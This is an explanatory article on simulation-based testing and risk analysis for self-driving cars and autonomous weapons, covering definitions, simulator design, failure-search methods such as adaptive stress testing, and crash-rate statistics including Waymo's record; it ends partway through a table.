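# Simulation-based testing and risk analysis for autonomous vehicles and weapons

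## What is a virtual proving ground, and what is tested in it?

A virtual proving ground is a simulated environment where engineers test an autonomous system, or only its software. It is named after the closed tracks and firing ranges where carmakers and armies try out new equipment. Developers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons use these environments because the situations that matter most are rare, dangerous or expensive to stage. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) was written by employees of companies that sell simulators, but it is hard to dispute its main point that complex systems typically fail when several things coincide, such as bad weather, odd behaviour by another road user and a sensor near the edge of its working range. A test team might wait years for that combination on a public road, but in a simulator it can write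 the combination into a file and run it as often as it likes. Simulation also saves the munitions that live weapons tests would use up.

### The systems under test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, make up its operational design domain (ODD). Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is not an ADS, because a person still has to watch the road. SAE International, an engineering society, puts such driver aids at levels 0 to 2 of its widely used scale of driving automation. At levels 4 and 5, the designers cannot count on a person to take over when something goes wrong. The ODD also determines which tests are useful. For example, a million simulated miles of dry motorway are poor evidence about a taxi that will work in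 a wet city centre.

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually start from the definition in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

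Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. Coley and colleagues reported in 2019 that the UK Ministry of Defence distinguished "automated" from "autonomous" weapons and held that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. That seems wrong under the American definition, because the Harpy, an Israeli munition already in service, can fly to an area where nobody has located a target, circle while it searches for radar emissions, compare any it detects with a stored library of hostile radars, and dive on a match.

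Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, uses the Harpy as an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an essay on the talks in Geneva about a common definition. A Group of Governmental Experts has been meeting there under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its members argued for two years over whether to include the verb "identify". The group's May 2025 draft covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, several delegations were content with that wording, while a few insisted on adding "identify". The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the word again.

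Adding "identify" to "select and engage" could narrow the definition, because a government might argue that a small human part in identifying targets takes its weapon outside the rules. Sari objects more fundamentally that neither identifying nor selecting is a single act done wholly by a person or wholly by a machine. With the Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble the library and set how close a match must be. The munition then gathers signals, checks whether they match and picks one emitter. Sari would go back to "select and engage", with selecting understood to include identifying.

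According to a UN transcript, the group's chair addressed part of the worry in September 2026 by explaining that a weapon still falls within the definition if people set only a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. The group adopted its report by consensus that month. But in November, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the convention's members from opening treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding.

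The dispute matters in practice for testing. Engineers can review at a desk whatever people set before launch, such as the Harpy's library, but they have to test what the machine does after launch.

### Inside the simulator

Every virtual proving ground needs a world model, which contains the roads or terrain, the buildings, the light and the weather. The car industry has common file formats for some of this, including OpenDRIVE for the road network and OpenSCENARIO for whatever moves on it. Sensor models then turn the simulated world into the data that a camera, a radar or a lidar (a laser scanner) would produce, including noise and raindrops. More detail takes more computing time, so Coley and colleagues suggest a very detailed model for testing a sensor by itself and a simpler one for testing the whole vehicle.

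A dynamics model calculates how the machine responds to a command, such as how quickly a loaded car slows on a wet road or how tightly a missile can turn. A driving simulator also includes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who can be erratic but seldom try to defeat the car. A weapons simulator needs opponents who try to defeat the weapon.

The Department of Defense advises testing the real system's exact software where practical. The alternative is what it calls a cognitive model, an abstract stand-in for the machine's decision-making. Cognitive models are useful before the real software exists, but passing a test with one is weak evidence about the software that later replaces it.

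The last part is the rule that scores a run. For a car, much of the rule is geometry, such as whether the car touched anything and how much room it left. A car's actions are essentially accelerating, braking and steering, but a military system may also switch on a fire-control radar or release a weapon. Whether it should have done so depends on the mission, the rules of engagement and the law, which is much harder to write as a formula.

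### One test, from scenario file to verdict

A team might want to test how a car copes with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. In this example, which uses illustrative figures, the scenario file places the van at the kerb, the pedestrian behind it and the car in its lane at 50 km/h on a dry road. The file also includes a trigger that makes the pedestrian step into the car's path and stop there when the car is 20 metres away. Under the scoring rule, the car passes if it avoids contact with at least one metre to spare.

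The simulator moves forward in small steps, perhaps a hundredth of a second each. At every step, the sensor models compute what the car's instruments would register. At first the van blocks the line of sight, so the camera image contains no pedestrian. Then a leg and a shoulder appear. The software needs several images to classify the shape as a person, predict a path and issue a command to brake. The dynamics model calculates how much the car slows, the world model updates everyone's position, and the next step begins with the car closer to the pedestrian and moving more slowly. The run ends when the car stops or hits something, and the scoring rule then computes a score from the log.

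The arithmetic behind the verdict is short. A car at speed $v$ that starts to brake after a delay $t$ and then slows at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 4.2 + 13.8 = 18 metres to stop. It stops two metres short of the pedestrian and passes the test. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 23.5 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

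The team can't know the 0.3 seconds in the formula in advance, because it depends on how the software handles a half-hidden person in a dark coat in the rain. They have to run the software to find out, which is why they need a simulator.

### Replay and closed loop

The run just described is a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change the simulated world and the software has to respond to those changes. A cheaper method is replay, in which engineers feed the software data that a real car recorded on the street. The recording no longer fits once the software does something the recorded car did not. If a new version of the software brakes a second earlier, for example, the next image still shows the view from where the recorded car was, not from where the braking car would be.

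Replay therefore suits questions about perception, such as which image first leads the new version to report a pedestrian. It uses real sensor data, which are more realistic than any sensor model's output. Closed-loop simulation can show whether the car would have hit the pedestrian, which replay cannot, but everything that reacts in it is a model and may differ from the physical world (the "reality gap"). Some simulators combine the two methods by letting the car under test move freely while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths. If the car brakes, however, a recorded vehicle behind can drive into it, a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided.

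### How much of the test is real?

In software-in-the-loop testing, the system's software runs on ordinary computers and everything around it is simulated. With no physical components to wait for, a team can run tests faster than real time and run thousands of them in parallel. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real components to the simulator, typically the onboard computer and sometimes a sensor or a brake unit, so the simulation has to run in real time.

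The slower method catches faults that the faster one hides. Say the software reacts in 0.3 seconds on a powerful office machine but in 0.5 seconds on the computer that fits in the car. At 50 km/h the extra fifth of a second adds 2.8 metres, and the car that stopped two metres short of the pedestrian now hits the pedestrian. (Engineers often shorten software-in-the-loop to SIL. In the Department of Defense's guidebook the same letters stand for a system integration laboratory.)

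Armed forces also sort tests by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a live test, both are real. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test, simulated people operate simulated equipment. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing combines all three. For example, a real drone over a test range might fly with a wingman whose pilot sits in a simulator, against a dozen aircraft that exist only as software. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures. It regards simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against treating it as a replacement.

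"Virtual" has a narrower meaning in military use than in the phrase "virtual proving ground". Both meanings fit the Virtual Proving Ground, a simulation capability at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) in which people operate equipment inside synthetic environments. Dstl's *Virtual testing conducted alongside live activity at AWE* describes its use during an Army Warfighting Experiment, a two-week trial with an infantry battalion at Copehill Down. The experiment included an optionally crewed vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, surveillance drones, and a loitering munition that flies beyond its operator's line of sight. The simulation ran alongside the live activity and supplied evidence that the live activity could not.

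The aim was to learn how soldiers would use the equipment, how much mental effort it would demand and what tactics might suit it. These questions are about people working with machines. Dstl's account contains no failure counts or error rates, and the facility's name is not evidence that the weapons were tested for safety.

### Hazards, coverage and the two aims of testing

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. In the street with the van, the hazard is a car that holds its speed with a person in its path. A failure mode is a particular way the system stops doing what it should, and several failure modes can produce the same hazard. The software may mistake the half-hidden pedestrian for part of the van, wrongly predict that they will step back, or send the brake command too late. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare collision at 60 km/h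 can be a larger risk than a common one at walking pace.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the need it was built for, in conditions as realistic as the testers can manage. For example, if a specification requires a car to start braking within 0.3 seconds, a car that does so passes verification. But on a wet road at 60 km/h, the same car needs almost 33 metres to stop. If pedestrians there tend to appear 20 metres ahead, the car fails validation even though it meets the specification.

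Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, conditions or hazards that the tests have exercised. Suppose the team chooses four speeds (30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h), five distances at which the pedestrian appears (10 to 30 metres, in steps of five) and two road surfaces. That makes 40 cases, so running 30 of them gives 75% coverage. Even full coverage would provide no evidence about cases outside the list, such as a child on a bicycle, so someone has to decide what to include. The Department of Defense's guidebook has sections on safety, test coverage and a method of hazard analysis, but its glossary has no entry for hazard, failure mode, risk or coverage.

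Test teams have two aims, and results that serve one can mislead about the other. The first is to find failures. If the car always reacts in 0.3 seconds, it hits the pedestrian in 16 of the 40 cases and stops with less than the required metre to spare in two more, which gives the engineers 18 failed runs to study. The second aim is to estimate how often the system fails in use. For that purpose, 18 out of 40 is close to meaningless, because the team picked the cases to span a range and included as many on a wet road at 60 km/h as on a dry one at 30. To estimate a rate, the team would need to know how often cars in the ODD meet each case and weight the results accordingly. If a wet road at 60 km/h accounts for one such encounter in a thousand, the car's failure in all five of those cases would barely change the overall rate, but the engineers would still have a defect to fix.

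## How does a simulator search for failures?

The pedestrian test with the parked van had only 40 cases, so a team could run them all. Realistic tests have far too many cases for that, so the team has to choose which ones to run.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

Engineers commonly describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges, such as a car speed of 30 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian who appears 10 to 30 metres ahead. It may also give the probability of each value. A concrete scenario, the only kind the simulator can run, sets every parameter to one value, such as 50 km/h, 20 metres and a dry road.

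A single logical scenario can contain billions of concrete ones. Suppose the team varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance, walking speed and height, the brightness of their coat, the angle of the sun, the rainfall, the grip of the road, the length of the van and the gap to the car behind. With ten values for each of these ten parameters, a full grid has $10^{10}$ cases, and an eleventh parameter would multiply that by ten. The short simulations in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) took 22.5 seconds on average. At that rate, the ten-parameter grid would take one computer about 7,100 years, or a thousand computers about seven.

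Even this grid covers only pedestrians who walk at a constant speed. If the pedestrian could change speed by one of ten amounts at each of 50 time steps, the speed changes alone would give $10^{50}$ different walks.

### Random variation

The simplest alternative to a grid is to draw each parameter at random, which engineers call Monte Carlo simulation. This method doesn't require a theory about where the failures are. If the draws match the frequencies of real traffic, engineers can also use the results to estimate how often the system fails.

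A good system passes nearly every random test, so random testing is a slow way to find failures. If a car fails in one encounter out of 100,000, the team should expect to run about 100,000 simulations per failure, which takes 26 days at 22.5 seconds each. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in 2,000 random simulations. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions.

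They also tried random runs on the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic that researchers often use in place of real driving software. It crashed in 40% of these runs. A search method that finds many crashes with this formula may therefore find none with a commercial system. Much of the research on search methods has used this formula or something like it.

### Search guided by a danger score

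Guided search scores each run by how dangerous it was, rather than only as a pass or fail, then concentrates on the parameters that made the score worse. Pass/fail verdicts can't guide the search before the first failure, because a car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres and one that misses by ten metres may both pass.

A common score is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian 20 metres away has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. A genetic algorithm can use this score to search for dangerous scenarios. It starts with a batch of random scenarios and keeps those with the lowest times. It then builds new scenarios by combining parameters from pairs of these, changes a few values at random, runs the new batch and repeats. The assumption is that combining two dangerous scenarios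 will tend to produce a more dangerous one, but Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in their critical review, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, that this is only a rule of thumb.

Some test platforms adjust the danger during a test. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and simulated vehicles and uses an algorithm to make the surrounding traffic more aggressive whenever the tested car copes well.

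Danger scores can be misleading, however. Li and colleagues note that adding vehicles around the car, which looks more dangerous, can reduce the risk because dense traffic slows everyone down. To test how well such scores predict crashes, Naziri and Stocco took close encounters from runs that the car had passed and trained a classifier to predict, from time to collision, distance and relative speed, which encounters would become crashes after small changes. Only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged became crashes, depending on the type of scenario. In one type, crashes came from encounters with a time to collision above 30 seconds, which a search for the lowest times would have missed.

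### Fuzzing and near misses

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program altered inputs until it fails. In a driving simulator, the tester takes a scenario that runs properly, changes something in it, such as another vehicle's position or speed, and runs it again. Most driving fuzzers also keep or discard changes based on a danger score, so fuzzing overlaps with guided search. According to figures that Naziri and Stocco cite, the fuzzer DriveFuzz found an average of 19 violations in six hours, and AV-Fuzzer found about 50 failures in 1,000 simulations.

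Many fuzzers change the start of a scenario and then run all of it, so they spend much of their time simulating uneventful driving. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, starts from near misses instead. It takes a run that the car passed and picks out the moments when a vehicle or pedestrian came close to the car or crossed its path. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of a few seconds around each of the riskiest ones. It then restarts the simulation from the beginning of each clip four times, each time with one change to the nearest road user, either a different vehicle model or a different steering angle.

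The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and two research driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. One baseline applied the same cutting and altering to moments chosen at random. Another used moments flagged by SelfOracle, an existing tool that looks for camera images unlike those it was trained on. With ten-second clips and up to four moments per run, the three methods produced these average numbers of collisions:

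| Driving system | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |

Nearly all of Foresee's advantage came from InterFuser. On Transfuser, its lead over random choice was very small by the statistical measure that Naziri and Stocco used. They also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, with a clip around every second of every run. That search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, so Foresee finds some failures quickly but misses many.

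Foresee seems to find different failures than an ordinary fuzzer does. Over two rounds of testing on InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures, and Foresee found another 31 in runs that the car had still passed after DriveFuzz's changes.

Foresee also produced 30 new collisions in tests of Apollo, a more industrial driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. In most of them, another vehicle edged into Apollo's lane, and Apollo swerved sharply and then overcorrected. The wobble grew until the car left its lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench.

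### The boundary between passing and failing

Knowing where a car starts to fail is often more useful than having another example of it failing. In the test with the parked van, the car from the earlier example fails if the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and passes at 30 metres. The team can test the midpoint, 20 metres, which the car passes, then 15, which it fails, and keep halving the interval. The car then fails at 17.5 and 18.75 metres and passes at 19.4, so the boundary lies between 18.75 and 19.4. This takes five runs after the first two, while testing evenly spaced distances across the whole range with the same precision would take more than 30. With many parameters, the boundary is a surface instead of a point, and the search has to trace it. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, covered in a later section on weapons, searches for boundaries of this kind.

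For some situations, engineers can calculate where the boundary ought to be. Li and colleagues did this for a car that has to cross or join a road on which another vehicle has priority. The approaching vehicle is a distance $x_a$ from the meeting point and travels at the speed limit $v_l$. A stationary vehicle blocks the road a distance $x_f$ beyond that point. If the tested car accelerates, it reaches the meeting point after a time $T$, at a speed from which it needs a distance $B$ to stop. It can safely go first only if

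$$x_a \ge v_l T \quad \text{and} \quad x_f \ge B$$

With a speed limit of 50 km/h and $T$ set to three seconds, the car should wait if the approaching vehicle is less than 42 metres away.

They then tested eight openly available driving systems around these limits. Four were modular, with separate software for tasks such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end AI systems. All eight sometimes pulled out when the gap was slightly too small. At intersections with yield signs, seven did so in about half to nearly three-quarters of the test cases. The cases clustered around the hardest gaps, so these shares are not crash rates, but they suggest that testing near the boundary is a good way to find failures.

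The same experiments exposed a flaw in boundary search. Halving the interval works only if a car that passes a hard test also passes every easier one. Five of the eight systems, including all four end-to-end systems, lacked this property, which Li and colleagues call rationality. They passed a hard test but crashed in an easier one in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected types of scenario.

A car may behave differently when a test starts from a state the car reached partway through an earlier test. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had already braked to that speed from 30. A team that has found a boundary between safe and unsafe conditions should therefore also run some tests spread across the side it believes is safe.

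### Adaptive stress testing

Given enough freedom, a search can nearly always cause a crash. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure. They developed the method, usually called AST, for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and other researchers have since applied it to cars and trucks.

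AST treats testing as a game against the system. The tester is a learning algorithm that controls the disturbances, meaning everything in the environment that would otherwise be random, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the likelihood of a disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$. The tester looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

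$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states, such as all those in which the car touches a pedestrian. In words, the tester maximises the probability of the whole sequence, on condition that the run ends in failure.

At each time step, the tester picks a disturbance. The simulator applies it and lets the car respond, then reports the disturbance's probability, whether a failure has occurred and how close the car came to one. The tester doesn't need to see inside the driving software. It receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances over thousands of runs, by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

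$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant, often zero, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The miss distance is a danger score that guides the tester towards its first failure. The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence has the highest total reward.

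The penalty for ending a run without a failure has to be large. Otherwise, the tester could get the highest reward from a highly probable run in which nothing happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which brought the method to cars, set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.

The method returns likely failures instead of bizarre ones because its reward is lower for less likely disturbances. Suppose the disturbances follow a bell curve, so that one that lies $z$ standard deviations from normal lowers the log-probability by $z^2/2$. A pedestrian who makes a single leap, five standard deviations from normal, lowers it by 12.5. A pedestrian who drifts off course by one standard deviation in each of five steps lowers it by only 2.5 in total. If both cases end in a collision, the drift is $e^{10}$,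 or about 22,000, times as likely as the leap and earns the higher reward. A tester that has found the leap can therefore still improve its reward by finding the drift. A search that scores only the distance to the pedestrian would score the two equally.

"Likely" here means likely under the model $p$. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, but acknowledged that real behaviour may depend on where the car is and whether the person is paying attention. If the model is wrong, the tester will rank failures wrongly.

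The search can also settle on a failure that is not the most likely one, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. They add that if the search finds the most likely failure, its probability is an upper bound on that of every other individual failure. The overall failure rate can exceed this bound, since many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial rate. The standard reward also treats a scrape and a fatal crash alike, but a version in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) takes severity into account.

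### Results from aircraft, cars and trucks

The strongest early evidence comes from aviation. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of them. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

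With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and then all got the same instruction, so they stayed level with one another. ACAS X's developers already knew about this fault, so it is a useful check that the search can find a real problem without anyone pointing to it.

The first test of AST on a car was more of a demonstration. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model approaching a pedestrian crossing. The model ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and AST found collisions by exploiting this. The researchers acknowledged that their model was not a safe driver.

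Warner and colleagues tested a harder case, the commercial truck planner that had no failures in 2,000 random runs. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to the position at which the truck perceives the car. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. It used 1,300 runs in total, fewer than the random simulation.

They compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns found so far and then draws new patterns from it. DiFS caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, but its collisions were more varied than AST's. They were also more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,490 compared with −2,870 for AST, even though AST is designed to find likely failures. AST's collisions were less probable partly because it added errors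 in a direction that did not contribute to the crash.

Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement might allow rather than measuring real sensor noise, so the truck's sensors may never make these errors. Three of them work for Torc Robotics, the self-driving truck company that supported the research. Still, their result is better evidence than another success against the Intelligent Driver Model.

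### Scenarios from crash records

All of these methods search within a scenario somebody has already chosen. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, tried to choose scenarios from crash reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

The researchers sorted the crash reports by type of road, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there was a work zone. Each combination of these is a template, roughly a functional scenario. A language model, GPT-5.2, then rewrote a report's description, turned it into speeds, positions and gaps for a simulator called MetaDrive, and adjusted the numbers once to bring the vehicles closer together. To get variety from a small number of scenarios, the researchers grouped the reports into 20 clusters and made one scenario for each.

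The system under test was again the Intelligent Driver Model. It collided in four of the 20 scenarios before any adjustment. All four contained a work zone, although in one the language model had added the work zone by mistake. Only 9 of the 235 reports involved a work zone, so random draws would seldom have included one. The adjustment then narrowed the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the other 16 scenarios.

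The scenarios follow real crashes less closely than they may seem to. Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 reports and dropped about nine-tenths of them, because the description was missing or the simulator could not easily reproduce the movements. When a report had no useful description, the language model made one up. It could also replace a crash that was the other driver's fault with a plausible alternative. Three of the 20 scenarios did not match their templates. It is hard to tell how much the crash records helped, because the scenarios were not compared with ones written by experts or picked at random.

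Records of past crashes also can't cover what has not happened yet. Of the 25 templates that Parashar and Fan allowed, 11 did not appear in the reports.

### When are two failures the same failure?

Researchers usually compare search methods by the number of failures they find. Li and colleagues object that many of these failures are duplicates. For example, the tool DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Li and colleagues had found in earlier work that only four of these accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with differences that should not have affected the car, such as an extra vehicle out of its way.

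This is a serious problem for ranking the tools. Foresee makes up to four altered versions of each clip, so several of its collisions may come from a single defect. Naziri and Stocco sorted collisions by what the car hit and from which side, but a frontal collision and a side collision can have the same cause. They counted 94 collisions for Foresee and 33 for random choice, which is good evidence that Foresee produces more crashes but weaker evidence that it uncovers more defects.

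One remedy is to group the failures before counting them. Warner and colleagues took 300 collisions that AST had caused and applied principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few underlying patterns. The collisions fell into three clusters. The researchers then reconstructed a typical error pattern for each cluster and replayed it, and the patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. AST's success rate of 94.6% is less impressive if the collisions are of only three kinds, but three patterns that reliably cause a crash are more useful to an engineer than hundreds of separate recordings.

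The grouping is still rough. For errors along the direction of travel, the first three components explained only 40% of the variation. The clusters also describe what the tester did to the truck, and one software defect could show up in more than one cluster. A more direct check would be to fix a defect and rerun every failed test, since failures that disappear together probably had the same cause.

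### Whose fault was the crash?

Li and colleagues also object that some of the collisions should not count against the tested car. They cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were at fault in 151. For DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 out of 31. In one experiment with randomly placed vehicles driving at constant speed, other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. Foresee may have the same problem. Naziri and Stocco describe its changes as small, but it could give the nearest vehicle any steering angle the simulator accepts, and the most common result was a side collision with another vehicle.

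Li and colleagues propose testing situations in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules. If a calculation shows that the car had a safe option, a collision counts as its failure. This makes it clear whether the car is at fault, but it leaves out drivers who run red lights, some of whom a self-driving taxi will encounter.

Another approach is to check whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash, whoever caused it. Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake and called a collision unavoidable if this exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the most its brakes could deliver. Of the nine collisions that DiFS found, four were unavoidable by this measure and five were failures of the planner. They did not report the same split for AST's much larger number of collisions. The measure may also count too many collisions as unavoidable.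 The required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a planner that had reacted earlier might have prevented some of them.

AST favours likely disturbances, which helps a little because it steers the search away from the wildest behaviour by other drivers. But likely behaviour can still be illegal. Speeding is common, so a realistic probability model would include it.

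How much it matters who was at fault depends on what the team wants to know. Fault matters a great deal when comparing two driving systems, because a tool that makes other cars ram both will make both look bad. It matters less to a designer who wants fewer people to get hurt and can make the car leave more room for bad drivers. In weapons testing, the opponent's role in a failure is almost no excuse, because the opponent is supposed to be trying to make the system fail.

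## Can simulation show how often a system fails?

The most direct way to find out how often a self-driving car crashes is to drive it and count the crashes. This works for minor crashes, which are common, but works badly for deaths, because Americans drove about 90 million miles in 2013 for each person killed on the road. Measuring the death rate of a car that is safer than American drivers would take even more miles.

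### How many miles would it take?

Suppose a car has the same small probability $r$ of killing someone in every mile it drives, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$. After $n$ miles without a death, $r$ could still be above zero, but a high value would make such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

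$$(1-r)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is almost exactly $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a million miles without a death shows only that a fleet's death rate is probably below three per million miles. That limit is nearly 300 times the rate for human drivers.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous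 mode from 2009 to 2015.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which there would be 96 deaths. The injury rate takes far fewer miles to test. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

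These calculations use no information about the car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, objects that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so driving adds to confidence they already have. If the earlier evidence were worth 200 million clean miles, for example, the fleet would need only 75 million more. But someone has to justify the 200 million figure, and the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

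### Waymo's record

Google's project became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
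| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo also expressed the gap as a number of crashes for the first time, with 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The figure for serious injuries comes from about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, despite the small count. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below 58.

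The human figures are less certain than they look. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction to about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo uses a sober, attentive driver as a reference in some of its other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

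The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 crashes per million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

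Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers on the streets where they drove. The comparisons are not yet evidence about deaths. The fleet has driven almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo says it still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

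The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and snow, which is rare in its current cities. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

### New cities and new software

Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its five areas, according to its figures, although these omit any crash whose police report the company could not obtain in time. The rule of three shows how much each clean record is worth:

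| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

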